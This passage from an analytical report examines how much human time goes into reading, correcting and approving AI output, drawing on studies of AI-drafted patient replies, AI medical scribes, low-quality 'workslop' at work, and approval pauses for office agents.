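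OpenAI's later launches don't continue the series of GDPval win rates. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA v2. These ratings rank models against each other, so they can't replace the win rate in the formula. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score.

### Reading and writing replies to patients

Hospitals can measure how long clinicians spend checking AI output during ordinary work because record systems log what they click and when. The AI tools in these studies only write drafts and are not agents, but clinicians, like users of agents, must read the output, correct it and take responsibility for it.

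In 2023, UC San Diego Health began using AI to draft replies to some patient messages, such as questions about test results or requests for refills. Physicians could start from the draft or from a blank page. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) followed 122 physicians. The researchers randomly assigned the 52 volunteers to get the drafts either immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 physicians never got them.

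The logs covered 10,679 replies. Reading time ran from when the physician last selected the message to when they started a reply, and writing time ran from then until they sent it.

| | Change with AI drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Writing time | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

These are percentage changes in very short times. Before the drafts arrived, the median message in the group that got them first took 26 seconds to read and 70 seconds to answer. At those medians, the estimated changes add about six seconds of reading and remove about four of writing, so the total hardly changes. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% cut in the time physicians spent answering messages, and the interval for writing time rules out a cut that large.

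One draft shows why the writing took almost as long as before. A patient had written about knee and elbow pain, and the AI's 103-word draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician's 59-word reply kept only the draft's first sentence about the knee, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much, and asked the patient to come in for an examination.

At 240 words a minute, reading that draft would take 26 seconds. If the physician would otherwise need 70 seconds to write a reply, the draft has to be usable at least 37% of the time to make up for the time spent reading it. Long drafts of short messages are therefore a poor use of AI unless they are usually right.

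The measured increase in reading time was much less than 26 seconds. Some messages had no draft, and physicians probably skimmed or ignored many of the drafts they did receive. They may also have read some drafts after clicking the button to use them, and the logs would record that time as writing.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a later study at a non-English-speaking hospital, found a similar trade-off. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, and those who kept more than a tenth of it finished writing sooner. But they took longer to read before acting, so their total inbox time was about the same. They may have written faster partly because the drafts they kept answered simpler questions, which a draft is more likely to get right.

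*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their workload. Like the developers in METR's first trial, they may have been judging effort rather than time. Some physicians at UC San Diego also valued the drafts' sympathetic tone.

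### Visit notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the note for the medical record. This could save more time than drafting messages, because a note typically takes several minutes to write. Checking should also be easier, since the clinician was in the room. But scribes sometimes invent details or leave out real ones, and a clinician who reads only the draft can easily miss an omission.

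The estimates of time saved vary widely.

| Who or what the study covered | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 3,442 physicians | 0.5 minutes per visit, or 0.2 more than non-users saved |
| 19 clinicians who used a scribe in most visits | 1.8 minutes per visit |
| 12 dermatologists | 20 minutes a day |
| 45 clinicians in 17 specialties | 2.6 minutes per appointment (median) |
| 10,336 emergency department visits | 1.2 minutes per visit |
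| Several sites | 13.4 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients |

The first three results come from *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of early studies. In the largest study, scribe users' note-writing time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. It also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for physicians without the scribe over the same period, so most of the users' improvement might have happened anyway. The remaining difference of 0.2 minutes per visit would save a physician with 20 visits a day about four minutes daily.

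The 19 clinicians who used the scribe in over 60% of their visits saved far more time per visit. People who find a tool useful use it more, so these results probably overstate what an average colleague would gain. The 45 clinicians in the result that *Beyond human ears* cites also did 29.3% less work on records after hours, which suggests they were not simply finishing their notes in the evening.

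*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared emergency visits with and without a scribe. After adjustment for differences between patients and visits, the scribe saved 72.6 seconds per visit, or about 24 minutes over a 20-visit shift if the physician used it for every visit. However, the scribe was not assigned at random, and physicians may have chosen it for visits that were easier to write up. The study also timed only work done during the shift, so time spent finishing notes at home would count as time saved.

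*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomized trial of two AI scribes, DAX and Nabla. Both improved clinicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire, and DAX also made their work feel less demanding. These results support the use of scribes, but they don't measure time.

The same review cites the multi-site study, where the 13.4-minute saving covered all work in the record system. That is just under 3% of an eight-hour day. Clinicians also saw about one more patient every two weeks, so some of the saved time may have gone into extra visits.

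Editing reduces the benefit, but the time in the table presumably already includes it, since clinicians correct the draft in the record. A simulation study, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, came closer to separating editing time from the time saved. Primary care providers saw simulated patients with and without a scribe. Documentation took 36.3% of the visit without the scribe and 11.2% with it. In a 20-minute visit, it would fall from about seven minutes to two. But the providers spent extra time reviewing and editing the AI's note, and the whole visit was not significantly shorter.

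### Poor AI-made documents at work

Clinicians usually deal with bad AI drafts themselves, but an office worker can send one to a colleague without reading it, and the colleague then has to spend time on it. BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab studied this in a September 2025 online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. They call low-value AI-generated work "workslop".

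Fortune (2025) reports that 40% of respondents had received such work in the past month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level. 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them, and 16% from managers or others above them.

Respondents spent an average of 1 hour 51 minutes dealing with each instance, which BetterUp says was about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. This could mean that the sender would have needed about 91 minutes to do the job, so the recipient spent more time on the bad version than the whole job required. It could also mean that the recipient would have spent about 91 minutes on a properly written document anyway, so the AI added only about 20 minutes.

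BetterUp also estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, and over $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 workers would total $22 million a year. At $50 an hour, $186 covers 3.7 hours, or two instances a month. Averaged over all 10,000 workers, that is about an hour and a half a month each, or roughly 1% of their working time.

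That is hard to reconcile with the same respondents' answer that 15.4% of all the work content they received fell into this category, as reported in The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Perhaps they ignored most of it and remembered only the worst cases when estimating the time.

All these figures rely on people's memory and their guesses about which documents a colleague made with AI. People also sent each other bad documents before AI, and the time spent on those would have to be subtracted from the total to show how much AI added.

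Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 US users of AI at work. According to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026), 58% said they spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 35% said they spent at least five. Yet 92% said AI made them more productive. Workers still gain time if AI saves them more hours than they spend on repairs, but repair hours alone can't show whether it does.

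### Approvals for office and browser agents

Agents are spreading to office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10% of users had at least three agents running at once at some point each week.

In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. A lawyer would need more hours to read all of this with the same care, but review time could have grown far less than output because much of what an agent produces may be commands and intermediate work that nobody needs to read.

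Published speed figures for agents that use a computer's screen and browser mostly measure the agent's running time rather than human time. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, with about 40 minutes of running time per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% with about 75 minutes. The test also gives credit for partly finished tasks, which in real work someone would have to check for missing parts and complete.

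In Codex, Astra can ask the user a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on reasonable assumptions where appropriate but waits when a decision has serious consequences. This cuts waiting time, though the user may later have to check the assumptions. Safety checks can also pause a task until the user has reviewed an action. OpenAI's launch figures don't include how often these questions and pauses occur or how long people take to respond.

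The timing of these checks affects how many agents one person can supervise. A coding agent can finish its work and leave it in a pull request until someone is ready to read it. An office agent may need approval partway through, because a payment or an email to a customer is hard to take back.

Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes and needs ten minutes of checking, and the person takes three minutes to regain context each time they return to it. If all the checking comes at the end, the fan-out is (40 + 13)/13, or about 4. If the agent instead stops every eight minutes for a two-minute check, each stop takes five minutes of the person's time, and the fan-out falls to (8 + 5)/5 = 2.6. The checking still takes ten minutes in total, but the person spends 25 minutes on the task instead of 13 because they have to regain context five times.
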